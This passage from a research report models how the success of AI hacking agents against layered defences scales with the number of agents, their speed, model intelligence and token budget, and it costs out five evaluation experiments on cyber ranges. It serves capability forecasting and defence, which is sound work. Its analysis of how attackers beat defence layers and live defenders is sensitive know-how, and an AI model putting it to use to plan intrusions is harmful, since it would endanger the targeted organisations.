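| Inference 2.5 times faster, a fifth as many agents | 43% | 9.3% |
| p is 31%, the bottom of its confidence interval | 30% | 5.0% |
| One more layer of defence | 26% | 4.2% |
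| Each layer fails 60% of the time instead of 43% | 93% | 32% |

Raising the correlation from 0.02 to 0.2 lowers the attacker's chance of success by 40 percentage points. Of the other changes, only the one in q has an effect that large. The correlation also determines whether more agents are worth buying. At 0.2, no number of agents can do better than 5 independent ones, and a hundred already come close to that limit, so doubling them adds almost nothing.

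Speed hardly matters in this example because a week is long enough for both kinds of agent to finish. If the attacker had only three days, none of the standard agents would finish, but twenty fast agents would have a 26% chance of a breach with the lower correlation and an 8% chance with the higher one.

Neither correlation comes from hacking data. In David and Gervais's study, three lone agents did as well as 1.4 independent runs, which would put ρ at nearly 0.6, but much of that reflects differences in difficulty between targets. The source of the correlation also matters. If attempts are correlated only because the attacker doesn't know how hard this target is, it is more exact to treat the chance of success per attempt as uncertain. Using a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with the same average and correlation, the chance of a breach is 68% for the lower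 correlation and 24% for the higher. Doubling the agents then raises the 24% to 28%, a much larger gain than in the table. The shortcut with A* therefore underestimates the attacker's chances here, although the chance of a breach still differs by more than 40 percentage points between the two correlations.

### Formulas from economics

Economists have a similar problem when they predict a factory's output from its workers and machines. They call the formula a production function. The best-known one, Cobb–Douglas, would here be

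output = k × I^a × N^b

where I is model intelligence, N is the number of agents, and k, a and b are constants. If b is 0.5, four times as many agents always produce twice as much, whichever model they run. Enough agents can make up for any shortage of intelligence.

A more general formula lets the two inputs replace each other more or less easily:

output = k × (s × I^r + (1 − s) × N^r)^(1/r)

The constant s sets the weight of each input, and 1 ÷ (1 − r) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. The formula is called CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. Suppose the inputs start equal and have equal weight, and the attacker then runs a hundred times as many agents on the same model. Output rises thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2 and tenfold if it is 1, which is the Cobb–Douglas case. If the elasticity is 0.5, output slightly less than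 doubles, and adding even more agents would never fully double it.

Economists who study research discount the work of people working in parallel because they duplicate one another's efforts. They count N researchers as N^λ, with λ usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, a hundred researchers achieve ten times as much as one. Bertalanič and Fortuna's law has the same form for large teams when β is between 0 and 1, with β in place of λ.

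Economists estimated these constants for people, firms and machines, so a forecaster would have to fit them again for hacking agents. A rough attempt gives unstable results. David and Gervais's three lone agents imply a λ of about 0.3 overall, but about 0.2 when the agents could read the source code and 0.6 when they couldn't. In the search for unknown flaws in Windows, raising the budget from 1 million to 3 million tokens per target multiplied the flaws found by 2.3 for GPT-6 Sol and 1.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The token exponent is therefore about 0.75 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, whereas Cobb–Douglas assumes it is the same for every model.

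Production functions such as Cobb–Douglas fit an extortion gang better than a spy agency. The gang's output is its number of victims, which can keep growing as it attacks more targets. A spy agency's output is its chance of breaking into one target, which can't exceed 100%. With a weak model, that chance may stay at zero however many copies the agency runs, whereas Cobb–Douglas predicts zero only when an input is zero. Intelligence also has no natural unit. A model that scores 60% on a benchmark isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 30%, and the fitted exponents would change if the forecaster measured intelligence by time horizon instead of benchmark score.

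### Studies that vary two inputs

Two hacking studies from 2026 varied two of the relevant quantities together. David and Gervais varied the model and the arrangement of agents for only $40.88 in model fees, but their three models were too similar to show how many more agents would make up for a less intelligent model. The three succeeded in 47.5% to 52.0% of runs, and the cheapest, Kimi K2, did best. When the agents had source code, only seven of the 20 targets could show any difference between models or arrangements, because nine were hacked in all 15 runs and four in none.

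Rani and colleagues tested two models, varying the budget per agent and the maximum number of agents. Each service got up to ten agents with $0.15 each, seven with $0.30 or four with $1.00. Those limits add up to $1.50, $2.10 and $4.00, but Opus 4.5 spent an average of $4.58, $4.52 and $5.51 per service. Agents could ask for more money up to four times, which probably explains part of the excess. An experiment that holds total spending constant has to control what the agents actually spend. Because the agents worked in a chain, the study also can't show what the same number would achieve in parallel.

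Neither study varied inference speed. Data is lacking outside hacking too, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey that combines computing and economics, calls for scaling laws that relate agents' performance to the tokens they spend on reasoning, communication, retrieval and memory.

### Five experiments and their price

The next table outlines an experiment for each of five missing relations. Its prices are based on AISI's costs. A range run of 100 million tokens costs $85, and one attempt at a narrow task costs $0.28 with a small model (DeepSeek V4-Pro), $6.12 with a medium one (GLM-5.2) and $12.50 with a large one (Opus 4.5).

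| Missing relation | Grid | Repeats | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success against number of agents at fixed total tokens | 100 million tokens split among 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 agents, working alone or sharing findings, on 20 ranges | 10 | $153,000 |
| Exchange rate between model size and number of attempts | Small, medium and large model on 20 tasks of each of 4 types | 50, 20 and 10 | $21,000 |
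| Change in that rate as models improve | The same tasks with two more generations of models | 50, 20 and 10 | $42,000 |
| Value of speed against a live defender | One agent at 3 speeds, or five slow agents, against 3 kinds of defence on 5 ranges | 10 | $119,000 |
| Success beyond 100 million tokens | 2 models on 5 ranges, with up to 1 billion tokens | 10 | $85,000 |

The total is about $420,000, before the cost of building the ranges and paying staff. A government institute or an AI company could easily afford that.

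Ten repeats are too few to estimate the success rate on any one range precisely, though AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that its range tests have used only 5 to 15 runs per model. Pooling 20 ranges gives 200 runs for each setting, enough to estimate the average success rate to within about 7 percentage points. With that many runs, the experiment would detect a large advantage for teams but could miss a 5-point advantage.

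Much greater precision is expensive. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) considers a simpler setting, where a model gives several answers to a question and a verifier picks the best. A standard design with 100 questions needs 192,000 answers to estimate the whole curve for up to 64 answers to within about 3 points, with 95% confidence. If each answer were a hacking attempt at AISI's average of $10, the test would cost $1.9 million.

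Sarkar and Baichoo also find a way to use fewer answers. With 64 answers, about three-quarters of the variation in results comes from differences between questions. An evaluator can remove that part by returning to every question instead of drawing questions at random. At that point on the curve, about a quarter as many answers should then be enough for the same precision. The same reasoning favours running every setting on the same ranges.

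### More agents, same total tokens

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) ran a small version of the first experiment, on code instead of hacking. It gave Anthropic's Sonnet 4 fifteen hard programming tasks and compared separate attempts with one agent that kept revising its work. With 1,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 80% of the tasks and the single agent solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 78% and the single agent solved 93%. A pair of agents, one proposing and one reviewing, did about as well as the single agent at both budgets.

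A hacking experiment might find a similar crossover, though at budgets thousands of times larger. To locate it, evaluators would have to test several total budgets. For some of these, they can apply a lower limit to finished runs instead of doing new ones. *Beyond Success Rate* considers such comparisons the most credible, because the model, tasks and runs stay the same. To check METR's concern about this method, evaluators should also repeat a few settings with limits the agents know about.

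All arrangements need the same model, tools and verifier, and the tokens in a team's messages must count towards its total. A short time limit would make teams look better even if they used tokens no more effectively, because twenty agents with 5 million tokens each finish much sooner than one agent with 100 million. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found a similar effect on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's models scored much higher in the Codex scaffold than in the Terminus-2 scaffold at the standard time limit, but allowing up to 32 times as long closed most of the gap.

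The experiment would be cheaper if results from small teams could predict those of large ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna's law predicted them with errors of at most 12%, but an ordinary power law fitted to the same small teams was off by at least 31%, and a logistic curve by at least 68%. A forecast from a small pilot can therefore be far off if it uses the wrong formula, and nobody knows which formula fits hacking teams. Testing teams of ten and twenty agents on at least a few ranges would show whether the extrapolation works.

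### Small models against large ones

The number of extra attempts a smaller model needs to match a larger one probably differs between finding a flaw, writing an exploit, moving through a network and sorting stolen data, so evaluators should estimate it for each type of task. Kim and colleagues' results support measuring intelligence by type of task too. Their formula explained 37% of the variation in held-out results with a general capability score and 41% with a score closer to the tasks.

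Small models get more attempts in the table because they succeed less often and their runs are cheaper. Even fifty attempts may be too few, since a model that fails all fifty could still have a success rate of almost 6%. If the large model succeeds 60% of the time, the small one might match it with as few as 15 attempts, or it might never do so. Evaluators should report the result as "at least 15 attempts" instead of treating the small model's success rate as zero.

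They also need to separate refusals from failures, and to test what happens when a failure has consequences. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a research agenda from the US Army Cyber Institute, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) point out that real attackers often can't repeat certain stages of an operation, because active defences would catch them. A second set of tests, in which a detected failure ends the operation, would show how much of the small model's value remains.

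### Does the exchange rate drift?

Repeating the comparison on two more generations of models would show whether large numbers of small models are becoming a better or worse substitute for a large one. A forecaster can't infer this from falling prices, because large models may improve at hard tasks faster than small ones get cheaper. Evaluators should record both tokens and dollars, so that they don't mistake a price cut for a change in ability.

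Saturated tasks are the main danger. If the small and large models both score 100%, their attempts appear equally valuable, even if the large model is far better at harder tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's narrow tasks are almost saturated. Replacing all the tasks would make the old and new results impossible to compare. It would be better to add harder private tasks with each generation and keep enough of the old ones to allow comparison.

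Providers can also withdraw old models, so evaluators should run the first round before that happens or include open-weight models, which stay available. They should test each generation both in a scaffold that suits it and in one used for every generation. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of a better scaffold for a change in the exchange rate.

### Speed against a live defender

An evaluator can study speed without a fast service by running one model at its normal speed and inserting pauses to make it 2.5 or 10 times slower, which keeps the model's ability identical. The experiment in the table also includes five agents at the 2.5-times-slower speed, to compare with one agent at full speed. An attacker with a fixed hourly budget faces the same choice when using Anthropic's fast mode.

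The three defence conditions could be no defence, automatic alerts with a fixed response time, and an AI defender. Evaluators would record how far the intruder gets and when the defence discovers it. That would test whether discovery depends on elapsed time, as in Lohn's model, or on the intruder's actions. Evaluators could also count how often each layer fails, which would help to estimate q.

Evaluators can't answer this question on AISI's undefended ranges, but AISI plans ranges with active monitoring, software that detects intrusions on individual machines, and real-time incident response. Commercial security products may act on their own and change their behaviour during the tests. Evaluators would therefore need to run the different speeds in random order and record which tool blocked what, or they might mistake a product update for an effect of speed.

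Even results from a defended range can mislead. Dotterrer and colleagues cite agents that succeeded in simulated networks but found nothing when tested on live company networks. They call for tests that combine whole chains of tasks, environments that adapt to the model's actions, and a baseline for what attackers can achieve without AI. They also recommend comparing agents with professionals and measuring how much AI helps people of different skill levels. These proposals would make p and q more realistic, but they don't include varying the number or speed of agents, so an evaluator would have to combine them with the grids above.

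### Beyond 100 million tokens

For the last experiment, evaluators would run each agent to a billion tokens and note when it completes each step. At 30 million tokens a day, a run would take about a month. That delay may be a bigger obstacle than the $850 cost, since a better model could appear before the run finishes.

AISI is therefore developing methods to forecast performance at high token budgets from runs with smaller ones. It also wants to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model stops getting further as its budget grows. Evaluators could test such a method on existing data by hiding everything after the first 30 million tokens, predicting the results at 100 million and comparing the predictions with the actual results. On The Last Ones, the prediction would have to use the number of steps completed, because no attack was completed within the first 30 million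 tokens.

The method could also mislead because success on a single task can rise suddenly. An agent whose curve is flat may be about to get past an obstacle rather than at its limit. Averaging over many long tasks reduces this risk, but few such tasks exist. A curve also flattens when a model runs out of steps to complete, so the ranges in this experiment would have to be long enough that no current model finishes them on 100 million tokens. In its first tests, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones and was still improving at 100 million tokens, but the later snapshot has much less room to improve.

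*When Agents Slow Down* shows that long experiments are practical outside cybersecurity. It gave each agent system five attempts at each of 14 problems, with a target of 100 million tokens per attempt, or 7 billion per system. At AISI's price for range runs, that would cost about $6,000 per system. The paper also offers a way to compare studies that count tokens differently. Because a model can read only a limited amount at each step, including cached tokens eventually multiplies the total by a roughly constant factor. On a logarithmic scale, this shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape. A forecaster can therefore compare how quickly two curves flatten even if only one study counts cached tokens, but can't compare their token budgets directly.
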